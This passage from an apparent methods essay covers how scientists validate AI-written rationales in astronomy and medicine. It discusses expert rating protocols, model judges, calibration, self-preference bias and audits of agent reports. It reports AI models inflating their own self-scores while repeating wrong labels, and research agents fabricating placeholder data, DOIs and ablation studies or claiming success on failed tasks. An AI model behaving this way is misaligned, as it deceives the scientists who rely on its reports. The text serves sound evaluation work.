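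The raters almost certainly knew Gemini's verdict. According to the instructions on *AI on Trial*, the Zooniverse page where they worked, they looked at the images, read the explanation, and judged whether it was coherent with the images. They then judged whether the "interest" level Gemini had assigned fitted its own description. Gemini's prompt tied that level to the verdict, with "no interest" for every bogus source, so anyone who saw the level could work out the verdict. Most of the expert explanations that Gemini had as examples also state the verdict, often in the last sentence.

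Agreement with the verdict could therefore have raised the scores. An astronomer who thinks a source is real may mark down an explanation that calls it bogus, even if every statement about the images is true. But scores and correctness could also be linked because the same error affects both the explanation and the label. If Gemini mistakes a round source for a streak, its description and its label will both be wrong. These two effects can't be separated using the published ratings. *Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions*, a study of medical exam questions, reports a similar pattern. Health professionals compared explanations by the model GPT-4V with explanations by experts. When GPT-4V had answered wrongly, 47 votes favored the expert's explanation and none favored the model's. When it had answered correctly, 19 favored the expert's, 15 favored the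 model's, and 61 were ties.

Random sampling also left few mistakes to examine. At 93.4% accuracy, 200 candidates would include about 13 wrong classifications. If the explanations for those 13 averaged 2 and the other 187 averaged 4.3, the overall mean would still be about 4.15. A mean above 4 is therefore compatible with very poor explanations for the wrong classifications, where a reader most needs a warning.

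Stoppa and colleagues describe no control in which raters received an explanation written for a different candidate. Such a control would matter because the explanations follow a pattern. Two of the 15 MeerLICHT examples describe different variable stars in almost the same words, each reporting a source in both images and a positive residual showing that it has brightened. Either text would be largely true of the other star. If swapped explanations scored nearly as well as the originals, the high scores would be evidence that Gemini had learned which few sentences usually fit, but much weaker evidence that it had examined each image closely.

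Stoppa and colleagues prompted Gemini to reason step by step, but the required output listed the classification before the explanation. If Gemini followed that order, the explanation could not have influenced the label, as with ICVision. The ratings support the conclusion that experts trust and value the explanations. Stoppa and colleagues also claim that the explanations bring greater transparency, but they did not test what produced the labels, which they would have needed to do to support that claim.

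### Cases that experts cannot settle

Expert review works best when the expert could have reached the right answer from the same evidence. In *AstroAlertBench*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found a task where experts often could not. The researchers gave models the same kind of image triplet, plus measurements such as brightness and the number of earlier detections, and asked for one of five labels: artefact, asteroid, supernova, variable star or active galactic nucleus (AGN), the bright centre of a galaxy whose black hole is pulling in matter. Five astronomers, two with at least 20 years' experience, labelled 15 of the alerts.

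The astronomers matched the reference label in 23 of 75 attempts (31%); guessing would give 20%. The best astronomer matched 7 of 15 and the worst matched 2. The astronomers chose "don't know" eight times in total. At least three of the five agreed on a label for eight alerts, but their label differed from the reference on four of those.

The astronomers were not necessarily poor judges. Five of the 15 objects were AGN, and a single set of images rarely separates a flickering AGN from a variable star. No model got more than 8% of the AGN right either, and Chen and colleagues suggest adding measurements of brightness over time. For such an object, a confident rationale for one label is badly reasoned even when the label is right. A rating form would hide this flaw if it had no option for "the evidence does not settle this".

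The same astronomers graded the rationales of 13 model configurations for one difficult alert, an asteroid. The rationale from Claude Opus 4.7, with its reasoning mode on, averaged 4.60 out of 5. It cited the telescope's record at that position, one detection in 1,489 observations, which fits a passing object better than a star. The rationale from Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 2.20. It first described the source as absent from the reference image, then called it a variable star partly because the source was "already present in the reference".

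One senior astronomer also marked each passage of these rationales as correct, partly correct or flawed. By length, 23% of the text arguing for the chosen label was fully correct, compared with 44% of the text discussing alternatives. About 21% of each was flawed. Chen and colleagues conclude that making a model consider alternatives improves its reasoning. But it may be easier to write something true when ruling out a label, for example that an AGN is unlikely because no galaxy is visible. One astronomer's marks on one alert aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Marking each passage is still useful because, unlike a single grade for the whole text, it shows a developer which sentence failed.

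### Correct answers with invalid reasoning

People usually check the reasoning behind a label only when the label is wrong. *A systematic evaluation of vision-language models for observational astronomical reasoning tasks* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasoning behind right answers. Its benchmark, AstroVLBench, has over 4,100 test items in five tasks, all of which involve recognising AGN or telling their types apart. The inputs are optical images, radio images, brightness at different wavelengths, brightness over time, and optical spectra.

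They audited the reasoning only for the spectra. A spectrum plots an object's light by wavelength, and hot gas adds peaks, called emission lines, at wavelengths that depend on the chemical element. The expansion of the universe stretches all of them by the same factor:

observed wavelength = emitted wavelength × (1 + z)

where z is the object's redshift. A reader has to work out z before naming any line, because the same peak could be one element in a nearby galaxy and a different one in a distant galaxy.

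The models answered up to three questions about each spectrum: whether it contained both the hydrogen lines Hα (emitted at 6,563 ångströms) and Hβ (4,861 ångströms), whether it showed the broad lines of fast-moving gas near a black hole, and which of four types of galaxy it came from. One astronomy expert then read the reasons given for a random sample of correct answers, with 200 evaluations across six models. On average, 26% of the correct answers came with reasoning that was physically invalid, contradictory or unprincipled.

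| Model | Invalid reasoning among correct answers | Accuracy, both lines present | Accuracy, broad lines | Accuracy, galaxy type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14% | 73.9% | 87.4% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 28.6% | 80.0% | 24.8% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 25% | 66.4% | 80.2% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28% | 75.6% | 79.8% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31% | 82.0% | 80.6% | 27.8% |
| Grok-4 | 34% | 75.4% | 50.0% | 23.8% |

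Ren and colleagues describe four common failures. Models placed a spectral line 200 to 500 ångströms from where it belonged. They claimed that Hβ was stronger than Hα where physics requires the opposite. They mistook the ultraviolet lines of distant objects for the hydrogen lines in the question, and they confused narrow lines from thin gas with broad hydrogen lines. The paper doesn't report how many cases of each failure there were.

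One example is a distant quasar, a very bright AGN, at a redshift (z) of about 2.25. Its spectrum has a peak near 5,000 ångströms from carbon, whose light was emitted at 1,549 ångströms and stretched by a factor of 3.25. Both hydrogen lines, Hα and Hβ, have moved far into the infrared, so the right answer to the first question is no. Gemini 3 Pro reached this answer by identifying the carbon line and a second ultraviolet line, neither of which the prompt mentioned. GPT-5.2 and Intern-S1-Pro also answered no, but they mistook the carbon peak for Hβ and reasoned that Hα was missing.

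In the terms used here, GPT-5.2 and Intern-S1-Pro stated a false fact and drew a conclusion that follows from it, since a spectrum without Hα can't contain both lines. An astronomer would still have doubted the identification, because if the peak at 5,000 were Hβ, Hα should appear near 6,750 and would normally be the brighter of the two. A developer can't tell from a single verdict of "invalid reasoning" whether to improve how the model reads the plot or how it draws conclusions from that reading.

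The expert was also asked to judge whether the stated logic was "causally responsible for the correct decision", which nobody can do by comparing a text with a spectrum. Qwen3-235B scored 28.6% on the first question and 80.0% on the second, exactly what a model would score by answering no every time, and Ren and colleagues report that on the first question it detected none of the spectra with both lines. If it always answered no, its reasons about particular spectra can't have caused its answers, though they may have been valid, since many of the spectra do lack the lines. The expert still accepted about three-quarters of those reasons.

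The 26% also depends on the questions. When most of the correct answers are "no", a model can be right very often with a bad argument, and it would be right less often if it had to name the lines. The rates for individual models are imprecise. If the 200 evaluations were split evenly, each model had about 33, and the 95% interval would run from roughly 7% to 31% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 20% to 50% for Grok-4. The overall figure is more precise, at about 20% to 33%, but only one expert rated the answers, so we don't know how often another astronomer would agree. There is also some doubt about which answers the expert read, because the paper gives Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on the first question without examples as 82.0% in one table and 39.6% in another.

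### Earlier and later results in medicine

Physicians had found the same problem two years earlier. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4V 207 picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They prompted it to describe the image, then give the relevant medical knowledge, then reason step by step. GPT-4V chose the right answer 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for physicians without reference material. Nine physicians, each covering one specialty, then rated the three parts of every response.

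Of the 169 correct answers, 60 (35.5%) had a flaw in at least one part of the explanation. The physicians found flaws in the image description in 46 cases, in the reasoning in 21 and in the medical knowledge in 15. Rating the parts separately showed that GPT-4V's medical knowledge was mostly sound and that its most common problem was misreading the images.

The guidelines may have hidden some flaws in the reasoning. They defined incorrect reasoning as severely flawed and "leading to an incorrect conclusion", so raters who followed the wording had to mark the reasoning behind almost any right answer "partially correct" or "correct". The physicians could also see the official answer and explanation, which helps raters find errors but makes a rationale that reaches the official answer look better.

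Physicians who answered more quiz questions correctly also found more hidden flaws, with a rank correlation of 0.92 across the specialties. Weaker reviewers may have missed some flaws, in which case the 35.5% figure is too low. Since each physician rated a different specialty, differences between the questions could also account for part of the correlation.

GPT-4V is long obsolete. The most similar later study, *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* (Miki, Hirano and colleagues, 2026), tested models from 2025 on questions that are not publicly available. Two radiologists rated each model's responses to 94 questions from 1 to 5. They saw the responses in random order and did not know which model had written each one. They gave each response one score for its description of the image findings and another for its overall quality.

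Miki and colleagues don't count how many correct answers had flawed descriptions, but their totals are enough to calculate a minimum. GPT-5.1 answered 75 questions correctly and 19 wrongly, and 34 of its responses had a mean findings score of 2.5 or less. Even if all 19 wrong answers were among those 34, at least 15 correct answers had scores that low. The table gives the same calculation for the three newest models.

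| Model | Correct answers (of 94) | Responses with poor findings | Correct answers with poor findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 13 | 2 to 13 (2% to 16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75 | 27 | 8 to 27 (11% to 36%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 75 | 34 | 15 to 34 (20% to 45%) |

So by late 2025 the problem was much smaller in the best model, but it had not gone away. The comparison with GPT-4V is only approximate, because a mean score of 2.5 is a stricter condition than having any flaw.

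In one question, a pregnant patient had an ovarian cyst with a nodule on its wall that looked like cancer. All four models in the study correctly chose a benign cyst, but GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 never mentioned the nodule, the feature that made the case difficult. GPT-5.1 also put the cyst on the wrong side. A reader without the images would not have noticed the omission. A separate test suggests that GPT-5.1 could describe images poorly and still answer correctly because it relied mostly on the text. It got 75 questions right with the images, 73 without them and 69 with images from other questions.

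Both medical studies measured agreement between raters, and in both it was lowest for descriptions of the image. A second physician rated a subset of 34 cases for Jin and colleagues, and Cohen's kappa was 0.47 for the image description, 0.56 for medical knowledge and 0.70 for the reasoning. The two radiologists in the Japanese study reached a weighted kappa of 0.65 for findings and 0.77 overall. The criteria with more agreement were also the ones that took the final answer into account, so raters may have agreed partly because they both knew the answer was right.

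Even simple yes/no criteria can produce misleading scores. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, had two radiologists judge whether each response identified the abnormality in an image and whether it gave the right location. They judged that Gemini 3 Pro identified the abnormality in 175 of 198 cases and gave the right location in 189, so in at least 14 cases it received credit for locating something it had not identified. The question text may have given the location away, or the raters may have accepted the right organ as enough. Testing the rating form on a few dozen responses beforehand would reveal such problems.

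### A rating protocol

These studies suggest a procedure a laboratory could use for its own curation system. Its main feature is that raters receive the information in stages and can't change an earlier answer after learning more.

| Stage | What the rater has | What the rater records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The data | Their own label, or "cannot tell", and the evidence that settled it |
| 2 | The data and the rationale, without its verdict | Whether each stated fact is true, and which decisive evidence is missing |
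| 3 | A different item's stated facts, without the data | The label those facts would support if they were true |
| 4 | Everything, including the system's label | Comments, kept apart from the earlier ratings |

The first stage gives an independent opinion to compare with the system's and identifies the items that the data can't settle. For the second stage, someone outside the panel has to remove the label and any sentence that gives it away, such as "this confirms that the source is bogus".

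The third stage tests the inference by itself. If the rationale for labelling the invented unit Noise listed a clean baseline, no refractory violations and 40 minutes of silence, a neuroscientist who had only those facts would probably keep the unit. The facts are true, so the fault lies in the inference. For the distant quasar, a rater would conclude from "Hβ is present and Hα is absent" that the answer is no, but the second stage would already have marked the claim about Hβ as false. Raters need a different item at this stage because they can't easily set aside data they have just studied.

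The organiser plants flawed rationales among the real ones to test whether the ratings are informative. Some are swapped in from another item with the same label, and others have one detail altered, such as saying that a source "dimmed" when it brightened. If raters catch 18 of 20 altered details but give the swapped rationales nearly full marks, they are paying attention and the system's rationales are too general to distinguish one item from another. If they miss most of the alterations, their high scores for the real rationales are weak evidence that those rationales are good.

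The planted items also make it possible to correct the result for what the raters miss:

true share of flawed rationales = (r − f) / (d − f)

where r is the share of real rationales that raters flag, d the share of planted flaws they catch, and f the share of sound rationales they flag by mistake. To measure f, the organiser needs some rationales that specialists have written and checked. If raters flag 26%, catch 70% of the planted flaws and wrongly flag 5% of the sound rationales, the estimate is 0.21 / 0.65, or about 32%. It will still be too low if real flaws are harder to notice than planted ones, which is likely.

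At least three people should rate each item, and the report should give their agreement separately for facts and inference. For scores on a scale, weighted kappa is better than the ordinary kind because it treats a 4 and a 5 as a near match. In the usual version, two scores i and j on a scale with k points earn a credit of

1 − (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

so on a five-point scale a 4 and a 5 earn 0.94, and a 1 and a 5 earn nothing.

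When flaws are rare, any single figure for agreement can mislead. Suppose two raters each flag 4 of 200 rationales, with no overlap. They agree on 96% of the items, but their kappa is about −0.02. A variant that adjusts for rare categories, which Liu and colleagues report alongside kappa, would give 0.92. Because neither rater confirmed any flaw the other found, the report should state how many flaws only one rater found and how many two or more found.

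The sample should include as many wrong decisions as right ones, where enough exist. MeerLICHT's 3,200 or so candidates would have supplied about 210 wrong classifications, enough to rate 100 of each kind. The overall rate then has to be weighted back to the real proportions. If raters found flaws in 10% of the rationales for right decisions and 60% of those for wrong ones, the overall share at 93.4% accuracy would be

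0.934 × 0.10 + 0.066 × 0.60 ≈ 13%

and the report should give all three figures. Wrong decisions with true facts and sound reasoning deserve a second look, because the reference label may be the mistake.

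## Model judges and self-reported confidence

Experts rate explanations too slowly for a large survey. Stoppa and colleagues expected the Vera Rubin Observatory, a survey telescope in Chile, to produce about 10 million alerts a night. At half a minute per explanation, an expert would need about 83,000 hours to read the explanations for one night's alerts. Many developers therefore use a model judge, which is a language model that scores the output of another model or its own.

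A judge also adds at least one more query per alert, which takes time and money. Stoppa and colleagues estimate that a query to a large model takes several seconds, and that running one on every alert could cost thousands of dollars a night. They suggest screening the alerts with a fast neural network and using the language model only for the interesting or ambiguous ones.

A laboratory can use a model judge's scores in place of an expert panel's ratings of explanations, or to find decisions that are likely to be wrong so that people check those first. Evidence that the scores work for one use doesn't show that they work for the other. A judge that marked down every faint source would flag many wrong labels, because faint sources are hard to classify, but its scores wouldn't measure the quality of the explanations. A judge that rated explanations exactly as astronomers do could still miss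 a wrong label that came with a sensible rationale.

### Gemini's review of its own explanations

Stoppa and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro score its own explanations for the MeerLICHT candidates on the 0-to-5 scale their panel of astronomers used. Wrong classifications tended to get lower scores, both in the panel's 200 candidates and in the full set of about 3,200. The paper shows this in histograms but doesn't report how many errors a given cut-off would catch or how many correct labels it would flag. A laboratory would need both figures to plan its reviewing.

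The result supports using Gemini's scores to flag decisions. Using them as ratings of the explanations would require comparing them with the astronomers' scores for the same explanations. The researchers had both sets of scores for the 200 candidates, but they compared each set only with whether the label was right.

They then reviewed the low-scoring cases, added a few of them to the 15 examples in the prompt, and reran the analysis. Accuracy rose from about 93.4% to 96.7%, which cut errors from roughly 210 to 105.

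Stoppa and colleagues took the added cases from the MeerLICHT data and describe no separate test set, so they apparently measured the improvement on the same candidates that had supplied the new examples. If an added case stayed in the test, the prompt contained its answer. They don't report how many cases they added, but if they added 15, those could account for at most 15 of the roughly 105 corrections, so this kind of leakage probably explains little of the gain.

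A bigger concern is that the examples were chosen to fix errors on this test. One example of a recurring artefact could fix the errors on every similar artefact in the test set, but images from another season might contain different artefacts. The 96.7% is therefore probably higher than a user would get on new data.

The gain is too large to be random variation. Stoppa and colleagues repeated the original experiment about six months later with five new sets of 15 examples, and accuracy varied between sets with a standard deviation of only 0.23 percentage points. But Google had since updated the model under the same name, and accuracy now averaged 96.2% without any hard cases. A laboratory using the newer model might therefore gain much less from the procedure.

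A better test would split the candidates in half, draw the new examples from one half and measure accuracy on the other. It would also add the same number of randomly chosen examples in a separate run. If the random examples improved accuracy as much, the self-scores would have contributed nothing.

### AstroAlertBench

AstroAlertBench, which Chen and colleagues published in May 2026, is also a larger test of self-scores. It has 1,500 alerts from a survey of the northern sky, 300 for each of the five labels described earlier. Chen and colleagues tested 13 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Kimi models, including several models both with and without a thinking mode.

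Each model first restated six values from the alert's metadata, such as brightness and colour filter. It then wrote its key evidence, its leading interpretation and an alternative, and scored each of the three from 0 to 5. Finally, it chose a label in stages, first deciding whether the source was an artefact or a real object.

All 13 configurations restated the metadata perfectly. Chen and colleagues conclude that the later errors came from scientific reasoning, not perception. However, the metadata test covered only text, so a model could still have misread the images.

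A model counted as passing its own reasoning on an alert when its three scores averaged at least 4. Eleven of the 13 configurations passed theirs on more than 90% of alerts. The table gives a selection.

| Configuration | Five-class accuracy | Mean self-score | Alerts where it passed its own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, thinking | 60.6% | 3.99 | 67% |
| GPT-5.4, thinking | 51.1% | 4.19 | 92% |
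| Kimi K2.5, thinking | 49.3% | 4.49 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no thinking | 48.9% | 3.99 | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 41.9% | 4.89 | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, no thinking | 22.3% | 4.67 | 99.6% |

The most accurate model gave itself the lowest scores, and the model with the highest self-scores was wrong more than half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised only 1% of the asteroids but gave its own reasoning a passing score on all of them. A model that doesn't recognise a kind of object probably won't detect its errors on that kind of object when it reviews its own work.

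Across all 13 configurations, accuracy fell by about 31 percentage points for each extra point of self-score. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that more capable models are more self-critical. But much of the trend comes from the two Claude configurations and Qwen3.5-4B with thinking. The Qwen configuration produced both a self-score and a usable label for only 317 alerts. Without these three, the slope is about −19 with a standard error of 14, so the other ten don't establish a trend.

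The accuracy figures also depend on reference labels from another AI system, the image classifier of an alert service called ALeRCE, so a model that correctly disagreed with ALeRCE would count as wrong.

Chen and colleagues list a human baseline of 30.67% with the models' results. It comes from the five astronomers and 15 alerts described earlier, so it isn't comparable with the models' accuracy on 1,500 alerts. Active galactic nuclei (AGN), the hardest class, made up a third of the 15 alerts but only a fifth of the full set. Leaving out the astronomers' "don't know" answers, which counted as wrong, raises their accuracy only to 34%. On the same 15 alerts, Claude Opus 4.7 with thinking matched 8 labels, one more than the best astronomer, so the comparison can't establish that the model is better than a specialist.

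### Calibration and ranking

A model's stated confidence can be checked for calibration, like the repeated-run counts in the dwarf-galaxy study. Suppose a spike sorter labels 100 units and gives a confidence for each.

| Stated confidence | Units | Correct labels | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 51 | 85% |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| 60% | 10 | 5 | 50% |

The sorter is overconfident by 10 percentage points in every group. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages these gaps and weights each by the size of its group:

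ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct_b − stated confidence_b|

Here it is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.10.

The sorter's confidence is still useful for choosing what to review, because the less confident groups contain more errors. A second sorter that stated 77% confidence for every unit and got 77 of 100 right would have a calibration error of 0, but its confidence couldn't help find the 23 errors. A validation should therefore report calibration and ranking separately.

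Scores from 0 to 5 aren't probabilities, so they can only be tested on whether they rank correct labels above wrong ones. Chen and colleagues measured the correlation between each alert's self-score and whether its label was right. The correlation was highest for Claude Opus 4.7 without thinking, at 0.25, and was about 0.1 or lower for nine of the 13 configurations. Their counts can also be used to calculate how many errors a reviewer would find by checking only the alerts with a mean self-score below 4.

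| Configuration | Accuracy, score 4 or higher | Accuracy, score below 4 | Share of alerts below 4 | Share of all errors found there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, no thinking | 53.5% | 39.5% | 33% | 39% |
| GPT-5.4, thinking | 51.9% | 41.5% | 8% | 9% |
| Kimi K2.5, thinking | 50.0% | 44.2% | 9% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 36.8% | 27.7% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, thinking | 60.7% | 60.4% | 33% | 33% |

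At best, using the self-scores to choose a third of the alerts for review would find 39% of the errors, compared with 33% for a random third. Turning on thinking made Claude Opus 4.7 about 12 points more accurate but removed this small advantage. A laboratory that changes the model or its settings therefore has to test the self-scores again.

The scores may do badly here partly because the prompt told the models to rate the quality of the written reasoning, not just their confidence in the label. A model that called an AGN a variable star could have reasoned well from images that don't distinguish the two. Asking directly for the probability that the label is right would be a fairer test of confidence.

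A model's self-reported confidence may not be enough to show that its answer is right. According to *SciPredict AI Research Scientist*, models that predicted the outcomes of experiments were right only about 20% of the time, even when they reported very high confidence. Human experts also scored about 20%, so the task was hard, but useful confidence reports would have been lower to reflect that difficulty.

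### The retry experiment

Chen and colleagues also tested whether models could correct answers that the models themselves had scored poorly. For each of five configurations, the researchers chose 35 alerts where the model had scored its own answer below 4, attached that answer and asked for a new one. They report that they did not reveal the correct label.

| Configuration | Correct at first | Correct on retry | Errors fixed | Correct answers broken |
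|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, no thinking | 13 | 28 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, thinking | 18 | 28 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, thinking | 16 | 19 | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4, no thinking | 10 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected none of its errors, but its average self-score rose by 0.43. For one supernova, it repeated the wrong label, variable star, wrote that it had "refined the phrasing", and raised its evidence score from 4 to 5. A laboratory that accepted alerts with a self-score of 4 or higher would have accepted many of these errors.

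The retry prompt may have contained the answers, which would weaken the apparently strong evidence of self-correction in the Claude results. The example in the paper's appendix includes the earlier response, a field called "target_class" set to "asteroid", and an image path with a folder of the same name. Elsewhere in the paper, "target_class" is the name of the reference label. If the actual prompts had the same format, any model could have taken the label from them.

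The size of the improvement is another reason for doubt. With thinking turned off, Claude Opus 4.7 got 80% of these alerts right on the retry, although it had been right on only 53.5% of the alerts where it had scored itself highly. It also corrected 15 wrong answers without changing any right ones to wrong, as one would expect if it had the label. But it still got seven alerts wrong, so it can't have copied the label every time.

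In one published case, the model changed its label from AGN to supernova, which matched the reference, and explained that it had given too little weight to the source's distance from the centre of its galaxy. That reason is sensible, but if the prompt contained the reference label, the label could have influenced the change without the model acknowledging it, which is what planted-cue tests are designed to detect. Repeating the experiment without the field and the folder name would show whether this happened.

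### Bias towards familiar and fluent text

A judge's scores can also depend on which model wrote the text. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 vision-language models each write one-sentence captions for 4,500 photographs. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions, once with human-written reference captions and once without.

A model might give its own captions high scores because they are good, or because it gives all captions high scores. To remove these effects, Koyama and colleagues first rescaled the scores so that every judge had the same average and spread, and then did the same for every writer. A positive score for a model's own captions then means that it rated them higher than the other judges did, after adjusting for how high each judge's scores tended to be.

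All 12 models had positive rescaled scores for their own captions. The highest was 3.02, for InternVL2.5-8B, close to the maximum of about 3.3 that rescaling 12 numbers allows. The rescaled scores don't show how large the bias is on the original scale. Some models also favoured captions by others from the same family, as LLaVA-1.5 did with those by other LLaVA models. Koyama and colleagues suggest that judges reward text they would have been likely to write themselves. Combining several models' scores reduced the bias.

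These were captions of everyday photographs, and newer models have replaced the best of the 12, so the results may not apply to scientific rationales. Other studies have found a more mixed pattern with text. In *UDA* (2025), some judges overrated their own answers and others underrated them, with biases from −38% to +90% on one benchmark. A laboratory therefore can't correct for the bias by subtracting the same amount from every judge's scores for its own answers.

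*Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures the bias by subtracting a trusted judgement of the same text:

bias = judge's score for its own text − reference score for that text

Suppose a model judge scores its own rationales 4.5 on average and experts score them 4.0. The 0.5 difference could be leniency. If the judge scores another model's rationales 4.1 and experts also score those 4.0, leniency explains only 0.1 of the difference, and the other 0.4 is preference for its own text.

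Style also affects model judges. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites evidence that judges respond to the length and sentiment of a text, and to the order in which they receive two answers. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes earlier work in which models' revisions of their own text made it more fluent and strengthened their preference for it. A curation system that rewrites each rationale until its judge approves could therefore raise its scores without correcting any facts or labels.

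### Validating a judge

The expert panel described earlier can also test a judge. The experts and the judge rate the same sample of rationales from the same data, and the experts do so without seeing the judge's scores. The sample has to include rationales that the judge scored highly, because a judge's worst mistake is to pass a flawed rationale. Having a physician confirm the errors that a judge found, as in the dementia study, tests for false alarms but not for missed errors.

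The planted errors suggested earlier for claim checkers and expert raters can also test a model judge. Some of them should keep the facts but reverse the conclusion. Testers should report the share of each kind of error that the judge catches, since it may catch wrong numbers reliably but miss bad inferences. To test whether the judge prefers long text, they can add true but irrelevant textbook facts to some rationales and check whether the scores rise.

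The judge should come from a different model family than the system it reviews. This reduces the judge's preference for familiar text and makes the two models less likely to make the same mistakes, though they still can. On AstroAlertBench, models from all five families labelled most AGN as variable stars, so none of them would have been much use for checking another's AGN labels.

Overall agreement with experts can hide a high miss rate. Suppose experts find flaws in 100 of 1,000 rationales. A judge flags 40 of those and wrongly flags 20 sound ones. It agrees with the experts on 920 rationales, or 92%, but it misses 60% of the flaws. A judge that passed everything would agree on 90%. The share of passed rationales that are flawed is

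m × p / (m × p + (1 − f) × (1 − p))

where p is the share of all rationales that are flawed, m the share of flaws the judge misses and f the share of sound rationales it wrongly flags. With p = 0.10, m = 0.60 and f = 0.022, the result is 6.4%. The judge's approval has lowered the rate of flawed rationales from 10% to 6.4%, which is an improvement but far from a guarantee.

### When to rely on a judge

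A model judge is good enough to rank items for review if the items it ranks lowest contain clearly more errors than a random sample of the same size from the laboratory's own data. It can meet this standard even if it is biased or poorly calibrated. If it ranks some items badly, reviewers lose time on them, but they would have had to choose some items to review anyway.

People may stop checking the items that the judge did not flag, so the laboratory should also review a random sample of them. If reviewers find 6 errors in a sample of 300, the error rate among unflagged items is probably between 1% and 4%. For 10,000 unflagged items, that means roughly 100 to 400 errors, and the scientist can decide whether that many would be acceptable for the analysis.

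A judge's approval should not count as certification of a decision or an explanation if nobody has measured how often the judge misses errors on similar data, or if the judge is the same model that made the decision. A measured miss rate is no longer reliable after the instrument, prompt or model version changes. Even a well-tested judge, like a human reader, can't confirm from the text alone that a rationale is faithful.

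## Validating a whole analysis report

An agent that runs a complete study makes dozens of decisions and then writes one report about them. The report is much shorter than the record of the work, so the agent also decides what to leave out. Each sentence in the report can look reasonable even if the agent described a crashed step as if it had finished, omitted analyses that gave a different result, or drew a conclusion that goes beyond the data.

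*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu et al., 2025) describes an agent from the company Edison Scientific that works on this scale. Given a dataset and a research objective, Kosmos runs for up to 12 hours. An average run includes 166 data-analysis tasks, 36 literature searches and 42,000 lines of code. Kosmos then writes up three or four discoveries. Each write-up makes about 25 claims and draws on eight or nine tasks in total. Even if no two discoveries share a task, the write-ups draw on only about 36 of the 202 analyses and searches. Many of the others were probably dead ends that readers don't need to know about, but some may have contradicted a claim that Kosmos kept.

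### How errors accumulate

If a report contains n statements, each has the same probability r of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

P = rⁿ

If a report contains 40 statements that each independently have a 98% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. More than half of such reports would contain at least one error, even though a reader who checked a single statement would almost always find it correct.

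| Reliability of each statement | 10 statements | 40 statements | 100 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 82% | 45% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 90% |

Errors in real reports tend to cluster, because many statements depend on the same early step. If an agent loads the wrong recording for one mouse, every later average that includes that mouse is wrong. Clustering makes error-free reports more common than the formula predicts, but a faulty report then has many errors instead of one. The early steps, such as loading the data, excluding animals and labelling units, are therefore worth checking first.

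Some errors also matter more than others. If the main conclusion depends on only six of the 40 statements, the chance that all six are right is 0.98⁶, or about 89%. A tester with little time should identify those statements, check all of them, and then sample the rest.

### Analyses that never took place

*From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), which covers agents in the Earth sciences, lists several cases of invented work. After a download failed, agents took values from a random-number generator and stored them in variables named as if they held a model's output. In one literature review, an agent cited 21 DOIs (permanent identifiers for papers), 7 of which had not appeared in any of its search results. Another agent retrieved the same temperature field five times and computed nothing from it. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) cites analyses of agents' logs that similarly found agents generating placeholder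 data after a failed run and then reporting results as if the analysis had worked.

Asking an agent to improve its report can lead it to invent results. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes an agent that revised its papers after comments from an AI reviewer. When the reviewer asked for more ablation studies, which test a method with one part removed, the agent often invented them, and its review score went up. Telling the agent not to invent data didn't reliably stop it unless it also received enough real results to write about.

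The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that one agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks in the EviBound test, but none passed verification. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a benchmark, MLR-Bench, that found fabricated or invalidated results in about 80% of inspected cases. These figures come from different agents and tasks, so a laboratory can't use them to predict its own error rate, but they are a good reason to check an agent's claim that a step succeeded.

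*Beyond fabrication* also distinguishes fabricated numbers, which no analysis produced, from misattributed numbers, which an analysis did produce but the report assigns to the wrong experiment, metric or run. Searching the output files will expose a fabricated number, but a misattributed one will turn up in the files and look genuine.

### Freezing and rerunning the analysis

Before checking anything, the tester saves a fixed copy of the raw data, the code, the software versions, the random seeds, the prompts and every model response. The system that runs the code should record the execution trace, because a log written by the agent would itself need checking. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests storing reasoning traces, intermediate data and code, at least temporarily, so that others can look for incompetent or fraudulent work.

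The tester then runs the saved code from start to finish in an empty folder, because a file left over from an earlier attempt can hide the failure of the step that should have produced it. If a vision-language model labelled the units, the tester first reuses its saved labels to check the rest of the analysis, and later queries the model again to measure how much the labels vary.

Rerunning the code is different from rerunning the agent. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that separate Kosmos runs may not make the same discoveries. A different result from a second run therefore doesn't prove the first report wrong, but a scientist should want to know how often repeated runs reach the same main conclusion.

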